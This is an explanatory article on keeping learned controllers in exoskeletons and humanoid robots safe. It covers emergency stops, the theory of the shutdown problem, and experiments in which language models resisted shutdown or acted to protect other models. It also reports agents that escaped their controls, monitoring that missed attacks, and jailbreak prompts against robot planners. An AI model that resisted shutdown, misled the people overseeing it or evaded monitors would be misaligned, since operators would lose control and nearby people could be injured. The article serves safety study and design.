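Hard limits and the proof for the one-joint filter remain valid after an update as long as the update cannot alter the limits. A therapist's angle limits can be stored on a separate computer that the learning software cannot access. A designer can also restrict the learning itself. If adaptation can change an approved controller's torque by at most 2 newton metres, every later version stays within 2 newton metres of what that controller would have applied at the same moment. The wearer's movement may still diverge over several steps, so the approved controller has to tolerate that difference.

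### When both make the same mistake

The calculation with 99 stopped commands out of 100 assumed that the controller's errors are unrelated to the safety layer's. In a conventional machine, an engineer can trace the wiring to check whether the controller and safety layer use the same angle sensor. A shared mistake is harder to rule out if both have to recognise a hand in a camera image, which usually requires a neural network.

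*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) describes a policy in which one such dependence is easy to see. One part of the system finds the objects in the image and lists their positions. Another calculates the movement from this list, the images and the instruction. When the researchers shuffled the positions in the list, success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, even though the camera images were still correct.

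The experiment did not include a safety filter, but one that used the same list could allow a dangerous movement. Suppose a hand is 5 centimetres from the gripper and the list places it 40 centimetres away. The policy moves towards the hand, and the filter allows the movement because it uses the list's position to calculate a distance of 40 centimetres. The person would get hurt even though the filter's mathematics was correct.

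In simulation, Singh and Kanjilal's detector found 99.5 per cent of the objects in new layouts, with a median error of less than 3 millimetres. But a filter that depends on this detector can't protect the objects the detector misses. If the detector misses a hand because of a dark glove or a shadow, it will probably miss the hand in the next image too, whereas the next image would usually correct a random miss.

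Exoskeletons without cameras can have the same problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* points out that a learned controller still produces a torque when a sensor drops out. The paper's proposed monitor may detect the unusual data, but it also relies on the sensors. If an angle sensor sticks at a value typical of standing, the data may look normal to both the controller and the monitor.

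Two separate networks don't solve the problem if the same conditions disable both. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success fell to almost zero. When they blacked out only the external camera and left the robot's wrist camera working, three policies still completed between 43 and 67 per cent of the tasks. A second camera therefore helps when something blocks the first, but not when darkness disables both.

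Combining different kinds of sensors offers better protection against sensor failure. *Synthetic Data-Driven Exoskeleton Control via Contralateral Gait Fusion for Variable-Speed Walking* describes a learned ankle exoskeleton controller that used joint-angle, motion and distance sensors and remained stable when some of them failed. The researchers tested it mainly on flat ground.

Shared perception will probably matter more as robots move into homes. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasises using cameras and other sensors to avoid collisions. The most dependable backup is a layer that does not need to recognise anything. A weak motor limits the force on a hand that no camera has detected, and a low speed limit reduces the impact. The wheel check that finally stopped the Cruise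 car was such a layer.

All of this concerns mistakes that coincide by accident, and a controller that acts against its own stop would need different protection.

### How much better are programmed controllers?

The Therac-25 and MCAS accidents show that programmed controllers can violate the same assumptions, and people who can read a program have not necessarily understood it.

Still, a readable program is easier to correct than a neural network. The physicist in Chicago could trace the Therac-20's blown fuses to the error behind the Texas accidents. An engineer who finds a dangerous response in a neural network can retrain the network and test that response again, but has no comparable way to check for related errors elsewhere in it.

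Learned controllers may nevertheless fail less often, and they are improving quickly. In *ΔWAM*'s comparison, π0 completed 53.6 per cent of the changed LIBERO tasks, π0.5 completed 85.7 per cent and the new policy completed 87.8 per cent. Singh and Kanjilal's policy, trained with objects in random positions, completed 55 per cent of tasks in which objects had swapped places or the task had changed, while earlier policies completed at most 11 per cent. Part of that gap comes from how the benchmark handled instructions, since π0.5 completed 26 per cent of the changed tasks with the correct instructions and 1 per cent without them.

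These gains are large, but the policies are still far less reliable than a safety function must be. The best policy in *ΔWAM* failed at 12.2 per cent of tasks under changed conditions. If a robot with that failure rate attempted 120 short tasks an hour, and only one failure in a thousand were dangerous, a dangerous failure would occur about every 70 hours. Performance level d requires a rate roughly 15,000 times lower. Halving the failure rate would extend the interval only to about 140 hours, so the robot would still need limits that make its failures harmless.

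A manufacturer can test which kind of controller is safer when the accidents are frequent. Suppose wearers of an exoskeleton with a programmed gait lose their balance once in 100 hours, and a learned controller halves that rate. A trial with about 4,700 hours of walking on each controller would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A hundred people, each tethered in case they fall, could complete it in a year with two one-hour sessions a week. A trial of that size could not show that the learned controller would drive a knee backwards less than once in a million hours, so the exoskeleton still needs its end stops.

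## What if the controller acts to prevent its own shutdown?

The emergency stop on an exoskeleton is designed for a controller that does nothing to prevent its own shutdown. VariLeg's program replays its gait until the power is cut, and nothing in it refers to the stop button. A neural network that turns sensor readings into joint angles doesn't resist shutdown either. But a system that plans towards a goal might, if it has information about its off switch and some way to affect it.

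In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) contrasts such systems with MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero plans many moves ahead, but it has no information about its off switch and no means of blocking it. An AI agent that can run programs, send messages or move a robot may have both the information and the means. Being switched off would usually prevent it from reaching its goal, whatever the goal is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

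This argument does not require a survival instinct. Here, "want" and "prefer" describe how a system chooses between options, not what it feels. But the argument is weaker than it sounds. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system can have several goals, one of which may be respect for people's wishes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that what holds for most conceivable goals reveals little about how a particular system will behave.

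### Learning from interruptions

A system can learn to avoid stops without planning, because they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do so for the same reason.

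Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of every action in every situation. After each action, they move its estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, but we can ignore it here. Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. When it rains, the button forces the robot to stand still. Q-learning still values going outside at 1, because the best next action was to carry a box. Sarsa averages the values of the actions the robot actually took, which gives 0.5. Since sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learning robot keeps going out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

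Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that with enough experience it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Sarsa lacks this property, but they fix it by using, in its learning updates, the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

The proof requires the training data to record the stop as an action of the robot. If the data instead show that the robot tried to carry a box and received no reward, Q-learning will also assign a lower value to outdoor work. The proof also requires the button to fail sometimes during learning so that the robot can explore every situation, although the chance of failure may shrink towards zero. Such failures are harmless in a simulation but unacceptable for an emergency stop with a person strapped into the machine.

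The main objection is that the result may not apply to many of today's systems. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it extends to policy search, which adjusts the controller's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers now train many robot controllers and language models with such methods. The result also covers only what a system learns from past interruptions, whereas a language model can work out from its training text what an off switch does. And a robot that acts as if no stop will ever come doesn't prepare for one, so it may be holding a load when its operators switch it off at two every night. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

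### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system that plans would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can bypass the switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

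Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the person wants them gone, which would make throwing them away worth 10 points, and a 30 per cent chance that they are important, which would make it a loss of 20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch working.

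The next table shows the same calculation for a more confident robot. The last column is for a person who makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and disappears at 100 per cent confidence, because the robot can no longer learn anything from the person's decision. If the person makes mistakes, the robot does better by bypassing the switch once its confidence exceeds about 95 per cent. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

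A controller is sometimes right to bypass its off switch. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use.

The main objection is that the robot's uncertainty has to be accurate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that the guarantee can fail if the designers make an error in the robot's model of what people value. If they forget that papers can be important, the bottom row of the table applies, and the robot treats any attempt to stop it as the person's mistake. This is a serious weakness because emergency stops exist for such errors.

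Whether a robot allows itself to be switched off also depends on what it and the person each know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, find out more and then decide for itself. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot can have reason to act alone when it and the person see different things, and giving the person more information can even make the robot defer less.

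### Thornley's shutdown problem

Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such an agent is difficult to design.

The first theorem links an agent's preferences to its actions. Suppose an agent that collects facts expects to find 100 if it keeps running and 40 if someone presses the shutdown button. If it does nothing, the chance of a press is 50 per cent and it expects to find 70. If it interferes and cuts that chance to 10 per cent, it expects to find 94. An agent that prefers to keep running will therefore interfere, and one that prefers to be off will try to get the button pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent does not mind interfering as such.

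According to the second theorem, a useful agent will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines short and long runs in which the agent finds between 0 and 5 facts. Between two runs of equal length, it always prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair consistently, it can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

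The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today would also give up today's 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from getting tomorrow's 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and impatient agents are less useful.

Thornley doubts that training the agent not to interfere with the button would be reliable, because there are many ways to interfere, including misleading the person who would press it. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its aversion to interfering might be too weak when the stakes are high.

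Thorstad objects that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes cares whether it obeys. This is a good reason not to treat resistance as inevitable. The question then becomes whether training has produced that respect, which a proof can't settle.

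*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would still prefer five facts to four if both runs ended at the same time, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Under some further conditions, it would then never give up anything it values to change when it is shut down.

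*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes training simple agents with a reward that falls each time an agent repeats a run length it has already chosen. The agents therefore learn to vary the length at random while doing well at each length. A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extends the method to language models. Thorstad reports that the agents in the follow-up came close to the ideal in small grid worlds, where they moved between squares and collected coins.

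Thorstad's main criticism of the remedy is that it makes agents forgo reward. In his example, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five, which lets it collect more coins. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins are at stake. If the short run yielded 1 coin and the long one 100, it would average 50.5, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. For a machine that can injure people, this loss may be acceptable. The larger uncertainty is whether neutrality learned in a small grid would carry over to a robot at work.

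### What experiments have found

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the model's behaviour in an earlier, text-only version of the experiment to conflicting instructions. Partway through a series of maths problems, the model learned that its next request would shut it down. It then had instructions both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. The researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt by the model to save its work.

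Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with the shutdown in 7 per cent of runs when it had no advance instructions about it, and in 84 per cent when the researchers told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. When they said that the shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even if they added that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models also complied every time with these clearer instructions. All three models complied if the shutdown came after the task was finished.

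These results are good evidence against a general drive to survive. They are less reassuring about stopping a machine, because an emergency stop fails in the same way whether the controller is protecting itself or trying to finish a task. One commenter on the post argued that the theory predicts a controller will block a shutdown to finish its task, and that people cannot write an instruction in advance for every case.

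The effect of instructions also varies between models. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. According to Thorstad's summary, an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Even when the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of trials.

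Conflicting tasks may not explain every case. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down, although the prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and broadest test. The researchers inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents working on programming and command-line tasks, then let seven current models respond. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the source of the tasks.

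The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check. In a third test, they hid false stop requests in files and data that the models read while working. The right response was to carry on. The table shows the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
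| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The signature check helped almost every model, so part of the apparent resistance was reasonable doubt about who was asking. Without the check, models that readily obeyed real requests also tended to obey false ones. But doubt does not explain all of the resistance, because in the tests based on real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When one order to stop mentioned that the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 tried to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

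In most failures on the programming and command-line tasks, the models continued the task, which is milder than sabotaging a switch. The models' stated reasons may also differ from what caused their behaviour.

Even so, these rates are high for a safety function. GPT-5.6-Sol's 0.3 per cent is about one failure in 330 requests, while the shut-off channel in the earlier example, tested once a month, failed once in 1,200. Four models had no failures in 3,000 tests each on the developers' sessions. Even if those tests were independent, the results would rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. The tests reused the same 50 sessions, so the evidence is weaker than that.

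### A stop that needs no cooperation

The contactor on the Levio back exoskeleton cuts power to the motors, and safe torque off blocks a motor drive's pulses, regardless of what the controller computes. These stops work whatever the controller's goal, as long as the controller cannot affect the parts between the button and the motor.

To find out whether a controller could prevent its own shutdown, engineers can trace the stop's path and check whether the controller could change any part of it. A network that outputs only joint angles cannot open or close a contactor. An AI agent with permission to edit files and run programs may be able to change a stop that runs as a program on the same computer, in which case the stop works only if the agent does not interfere with it.

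The usual failure calculations assume that a stop breaks at random, so they do not cover a controller that interferes with its own stop. Such a controller would act precisely when someone is about to use the stop. A second stop on the same computer would add little, because the controller could disable both. The designer can remove the controller's permission to change the stop's software, but this protection is only as good as the computer's security. A separate circuit with no data connection to the controller is easier to verify.

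A controller could still prevent its own shutdown even if the stop button has a separate circuit. A robot with arms could block the way to the button, and a model that talks could persuade someone not to press it. A hold-to-run switch helps with the blocked button, because the power stays on only while a person holds the switch. A radio signal that has to keep arriving works the same way. The signal must come from a person or an independent device, since a controller that sent it to itself could keep the power on indefinitely.

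When cutting the power is dangerous, as it is when the wearer is standing, the main controller must also be unable to interfere with the brake or backup controller that makes the stop safe.

### When there is no single plug

A large language model usually runs in a data centre, where many servers hold identical copies. The record of an agent's task can be stored separately, so if one server fails, another can load the record and continue. This makes the service reliable, but it also means switching off one server may not stop the agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how companies are trying to stop such systems by removing the resources they need.

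The broadest approach is to remove the computing power. An operator can shut down every server that runs the model, but this cuts off everyone else who uses it and requires knowing where every copy is. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid operating licence. If each licence lasted a day, an unauthorised copy could run for at most a day after the authorities stopped renewing the licences. Versions of this technology exist, but they would need better protection against tampering, and the countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

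A narrower stop withdraws the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. The model keeps running but can no longer use those systems. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that can do this for a single request, an agent or a whole company account. The company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That can only be true of systems that check with the product before granting access, and a key the agent obtained elsewhere would still work on systems that don't.

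Someone also has to notice that a stop is necessary. OpenAI revised its procedure after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitoring program now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible, but an agent that issues a command every two seconds could issue 900 in those 30 minutes. OpenAI says the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. The company aims to make the shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

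Monitoring can also miss the problem altogether. Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks in all ten tests and never caught 20 of them.

The quickest way to stop a machine that touches people is to cut the power to its actuators. A robot arm with no power to its motors can't push anyone, even if the model that controlled it is still running in three data centres. The model may still have access to other robots, so the operator also has to revoke the model's credentials.

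## Does the approach carry over to humanoids and other general-purpose robots?

Cutting the power makes a robot arm bolted to a bench harmless, but it makes a standing humanoid fall over. A humanoid also has no wearer to feel that something is wrong, and the people around it may not be watching. A robot run by a general AI model may load a machine in the morning and carry boxes in the afternoon, so its designers can't list every movement and object in advance. Some of the exoskeleton's safety layers still work on such a robot, but others work only if the robot first detects that a person is there.

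### Strength and speed

Collaborative arms stay within the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 by moving slowly and pushing weakly. A humanoid that does warehouse work needs more strength. Digit 5, which the US company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, is nearly six feet (1.8 metres) tall, weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms) and lifts 50 pounds (23 kilograms), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026).

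Holding 23 kilograms takes about 226 newtons, or 113 per arm. An arm that can lift with 113 newtons can push a person about as hard. That force is below the 130 newtons ISO/TS 15066 allows on the shin but above the 65 it allows on the jaw muscle.

The robot's moving weight is a bigger problem. Suppose Digit 5 walks into a person who weighs 75 kilograms. The reduced mass is 129 × 75 / 204, or about 47 kilograms. With a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 140 newtons, the collision formula gives a top speed of about 0.13 metres per second, or almost eight seconds per metre. At 1 metre per second, a slow walk, the predicted force is about 1,090 newtons. Soft padding helps, but it would have to cut the contact stiffness to a quarter to halve the force. The calculation treats the robot as one rigid block, so a real collision would probably be milder.

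A designer can set a lower force limit for the arms than for the legs. The legs have to carry the robot's weight and step quickly when it stumbles, so a limit low enough to protect a bystander's shin could make the robot fall on the bystander.

The alternative is to lower the limits only when someone is near. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive says that a robot that meets a person in an aisle must first recognise a human and "not a stone pillar", then power off parts of itself. This lets the robot work at full strength when it is alone. But an exoskeleton's weak motor limits the force even if its sensors fail, whereas this limit works only if the robot recognises the person.

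### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, another US maker of humanoids, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. His complaint alleges that impact tests produced forces twenty times the pain threshold and that the company cancelled a project to certify its emergency stop.

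Gruendel says Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He also says it rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. A Figure spokesperson called his allegations false and said the company had dismissed him for poor performance, KMJournal reports. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. These accounts describe the start of the case, and its present status is unclear.

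If the alleged test result is correct, slowing the robot down would not be practical, because under the collision formula it would have to move at a twentieth of the speed to bring the force down to the pain threshold. The company could still keep people away from the robot, as factories do with strong industrial arms. The allegation about the emergency stop is more serious in one respect, because certification means that someone outside the company has checked the stop.

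### Stopping without falling

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, warns that immediately cutting power to a walking humanoid may cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard. FORT sells safety systems for robots and works with Agility, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the physics supports it. If a robot 1.8 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second.

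Agility uses a Category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that an earlier Digit stays powered after someone presses the stop button until it can stop without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) adds that a safety PLC, a small industrial computer for safety functions, meets performance level d.

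But even with a reliable safety computer, the stop depends on the battery, leg motors, balance sensors and balance software all continuing to work while the robot slows down. If someone pressed the button because of a fault in the balance software, the robot may fall anyway.

A barrier protects people in that case if it is farther from the robot than the robot can fall, which for Digit 5 would be at least 1.8 metres plus the reach of its arms. Earlier Digits had to work behind such barriers. Agility's chief business officer says in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't put walls around each of 150 robots. The article also notes that legged humanoids are a bigger risk near people than similar robots on wheels. A wheeled robot with a wide, heavy base stays upright without power, so using one on a flat warehouse floor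 would remove most of the problem.

FORT's technology chief proposes more graded responses, in which the robot slows down, changes its route or pauses before anyone needs an emergency stop. He also wants robots to stay in constant radio contact with a site-wide controller that could limit their speed in crowded areas. With fewer abrupt stops, robots would fall less often. However, such a system has to estimate crowding and the robot's stability, which makes it harder to verify than a contactor.

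### A robot that kneels

Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without a barrier, which the company calls cooperative safety. Before Digit 5, Agility's product chief at the time said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that no humanoid had it. Neural networks detect people from the robot's sensor data. Depending on the situation, the robot moves out of the way, stops or sits down. It also signals with light and sound before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

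Kneeling puts the robot in a safe state. Its weight is closer to the floor and rests on a larger area, so cutting the power afterwards is much less likely to make it fall on someone. An exoskeleton that slowly lowers its wearer works on a similar principle.

But the robot needs time to get down. If it takes 0.3 seconds to detect a person and 2 seconds to kneel, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 3.7 metres in those 2.3 seconds. The designer should add 1.8 metres to keep the person out of range if the robot falls while kneeling, so the robot has to detect the person about 5.5 metres away. A person who comes round a corner 2 metres away reaches the robot after 1.25 seconds, when it is only halfway down. The detection and kneeling times are assumptions, but any robot that has to change its posture has the same problem.

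Sensors mounted elsewhere in the building could cover the area around the corner. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility has partnered with FORT to extend Digit's detection beyond its own sensors and to add a hand-held pendant that lets a manager stop a robot. The pendant works even if the robot hasn't detected anyone, but the manager has to notice the danger and can't watch 500 robots at once.

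The kneeling response also fails if the robot doesn't detect someone. Digit 5 has an independent safety controller, and its detection system runs on a computer from the chip company NVIDIA. *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* describes a separate safety processor on that computer, with its own power supply and clock. This processor can still react if the main processor crashes, but it has no hardware fault to react to if the detection network is running normally and misses a worker crouching behind a pallet.

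Even rare misses matter in a large fleet. If each of 500 robots encounters people 100 times a day, the fleet has 50,000 encounters a day. A detector that overlooked one person in a million would miss someone about once every 20 days. Most of these misses would probably be harmless, because the robot would also have to be on a collision course or fall at that moment to hurt someone.

Agility's operating record can't show how often this will happen. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even without a single dangerous failure, that many hours would rule out only rates above about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which corresponds to performance level a. The hours also come from earlier models, which worked behind barriers and rarely had to avoid anyone.

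Digit 5 still needs its final certification from an independent body. Agility plans to supply the first customers in mid-2027 and to sell it more widely late that year.

### Cameras that can switch protection off

NVIDIA also offers a design for using a building's cameras as a safety system. It is separate from Digit's own detection, and NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's sensors tend to mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. The camera system solves this by temporarily switching off the forklift's own protection:

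1. Neural networks find people and vehicles in the camera images and track them.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
3. Another program combines the reports from several cameras and discards those that are uncertain or too old.
4. A simple, non-learned program on the separate safety processor decides what the forklift may do. If the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, it mutes the forklift's own protection. When a worker enters or the monitor raises an alarm, it switches the protection back on.

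The last step resembles an exoskeleton's safety layer because its rules are short enough for engineers to check completely. The monitor also helps by restoring the forklift's protection when a lamp fails or steam covers a lens.

Muting, however, makes the forklift's protection depend on the cameras. Suppose the cameras and the forklift's sensors each miss a worker once in 100 times. If both are active and their errors are independent, both miss the same worker once in 10,000 times. With muting, the forklift's own protection is off when the cameras miss a worker, so the worker is unprotected once in 100 times unless the monitor raises an alarm. NVIDIA says the combined system is more reliable than the forklift's sensors alone. That could be true if the cameras are much better than those sensors, but the company gives no miss rates.

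The forklift would be safer but slower if the cameras could only add restrictions. The designers wanted to mute its sensors to avoid that slowdown. A compromise is to keep a limit that the cameras cannot remove, such as a low top speed inside the trailer.

### Harm without force

Force limits, stops and person detection guard against the robot's body hitting someone, but a general-purpose robot can also hurt people with what it carries or by leaving something undone.

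Suppose a robot brings an older person their tablets at home. Handing over the wrong bottle takes the same movement and the same force, about a newton, as handing over the right one, so a torque sensor can't detect the mistake. An emergency stop wouldn't help either, because nothing looks wrong until the person has swallowed the tablets.

The danger from hot liquid depends on its temperature and on who is nearby. A robot can empty a mug into a sink by gently tilting it 60 degrees, but the same gentle tilt over a child's lap can cause serious burns.

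A stove left on is even harder to catch, because the harm comes from the robot not giving a command, so a filter that checks each command has nothing to check. Stopping the robot can even cause the accident. If someone presses the emergency button just after the robot has put a pan of oil on the heat, the robot stops but the oil keeps heating, much as insulin keeps working after the pump has stopped.

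For a known hazard, engineers can often add a simple safeguard outside the robot. A medicine cabinet can compare a barcode with the prescription before it unlocks, a stove can switch itself off after a set time, and a mug can have a lid. Like an exoskeleton's end stops, these safeguards work whatever the AI model outputs. But each one covers a single foreseen hazard. A home contains thousands of objects, and some are dangerous only in combination, such as bleach and an acidic cleaner.

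In his review, Sárosi found that most studies of humanoid safety focus on physical safety, while fewer deal with cybersecurity, standards, or social and ethical questions.

### Checks on meaning

Developers cover hazards that nobody has listed individually by adding checks on what an action means. The simplest check is a set of written rules in the AI model's instructions, such as "do not hand sharp objects to children". Another is a second model that evaluates each proposed action, often together with a camera image, and allows or blocks it.

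Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested the effect of written rules on models' judgements of safety. They generated undesirable situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes, then compared the models' judgements with those of people. They also had a model write and revise its own rules. With the best generated rules, the model agreed with people in 84.3 per cent of cases, more often than with rules written by people or with no rules, but it still disagreed in about one case in six. Newer models probably do better, but they would have to improve enormously to match the failure rates engineers expect of a safety function.

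*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that combines a learned check with a non-learned one. People write general safety rules, and a language model applies them to the robot's surroundings. For example, if a rule forbids blocking emergency exits and the robot's map shows an exit at a particular door, the model writes a logical condition that the robot must not stop there. A conventional algorithm then compares the robot's plan with these conditions and changes the plan as little as possible to satisfy them.

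The researchers tested RoboGuard against prompts that tricked the robot's main model into making harmful plans. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 per cent to less than 2.5 per cent, without making the robot worse at safe tasks.

That is a large improvement against deliberate attacks, which ordinary users would seldom attempt. But 2.5 per cent is still one plan in 40, and the last step can only enforce the conditions it receives, so it will enforce the wrong condition if the map is missing an exit or the language model misreads a rule.

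Checks on meaning therefore rely on learned models where they matter most. A second model may have learned from much the same text and images as the first, so both may fail to recognise the same unlabelled bottle. Using a different model and a different source of information, such as the barcode, makes a shared mistake less likely.

A judging model also has to avoid false alarms. Suppose a household robot carries out 1,000 actions a day, and one of them is dangerous. If the judge catches 95 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of safe ones, it raises about 20 false alarms for every real one. The household may soon approve every request without reading it. A designer can reduce alarms by checking only certain kinds of action, such as those involving heat, blades, chemicals or medicine, but then the robot has to recognise those actions correctly.

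Finally, these checks mostly cover a robot's plan, not its execution. A judge would be right to allow a harmless plan such as "Carry the soup to the table", but if the robot trips on a rug, the soup may still land on someone. Robots need both checks on what a plan means and limits on movement, because neither covers the other's hazards.

### Standards for robots that balance

In early 2025, a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition and incorporated the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. The new edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade. The same reasoning applies to a humanoid that changes tools and tasks throughout the day.

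ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, as ISO pointed out when it proposed a new standard, ISO 25785-1. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for personal care robots does not apply to industry. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap by covering industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels.

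| Standard | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft |
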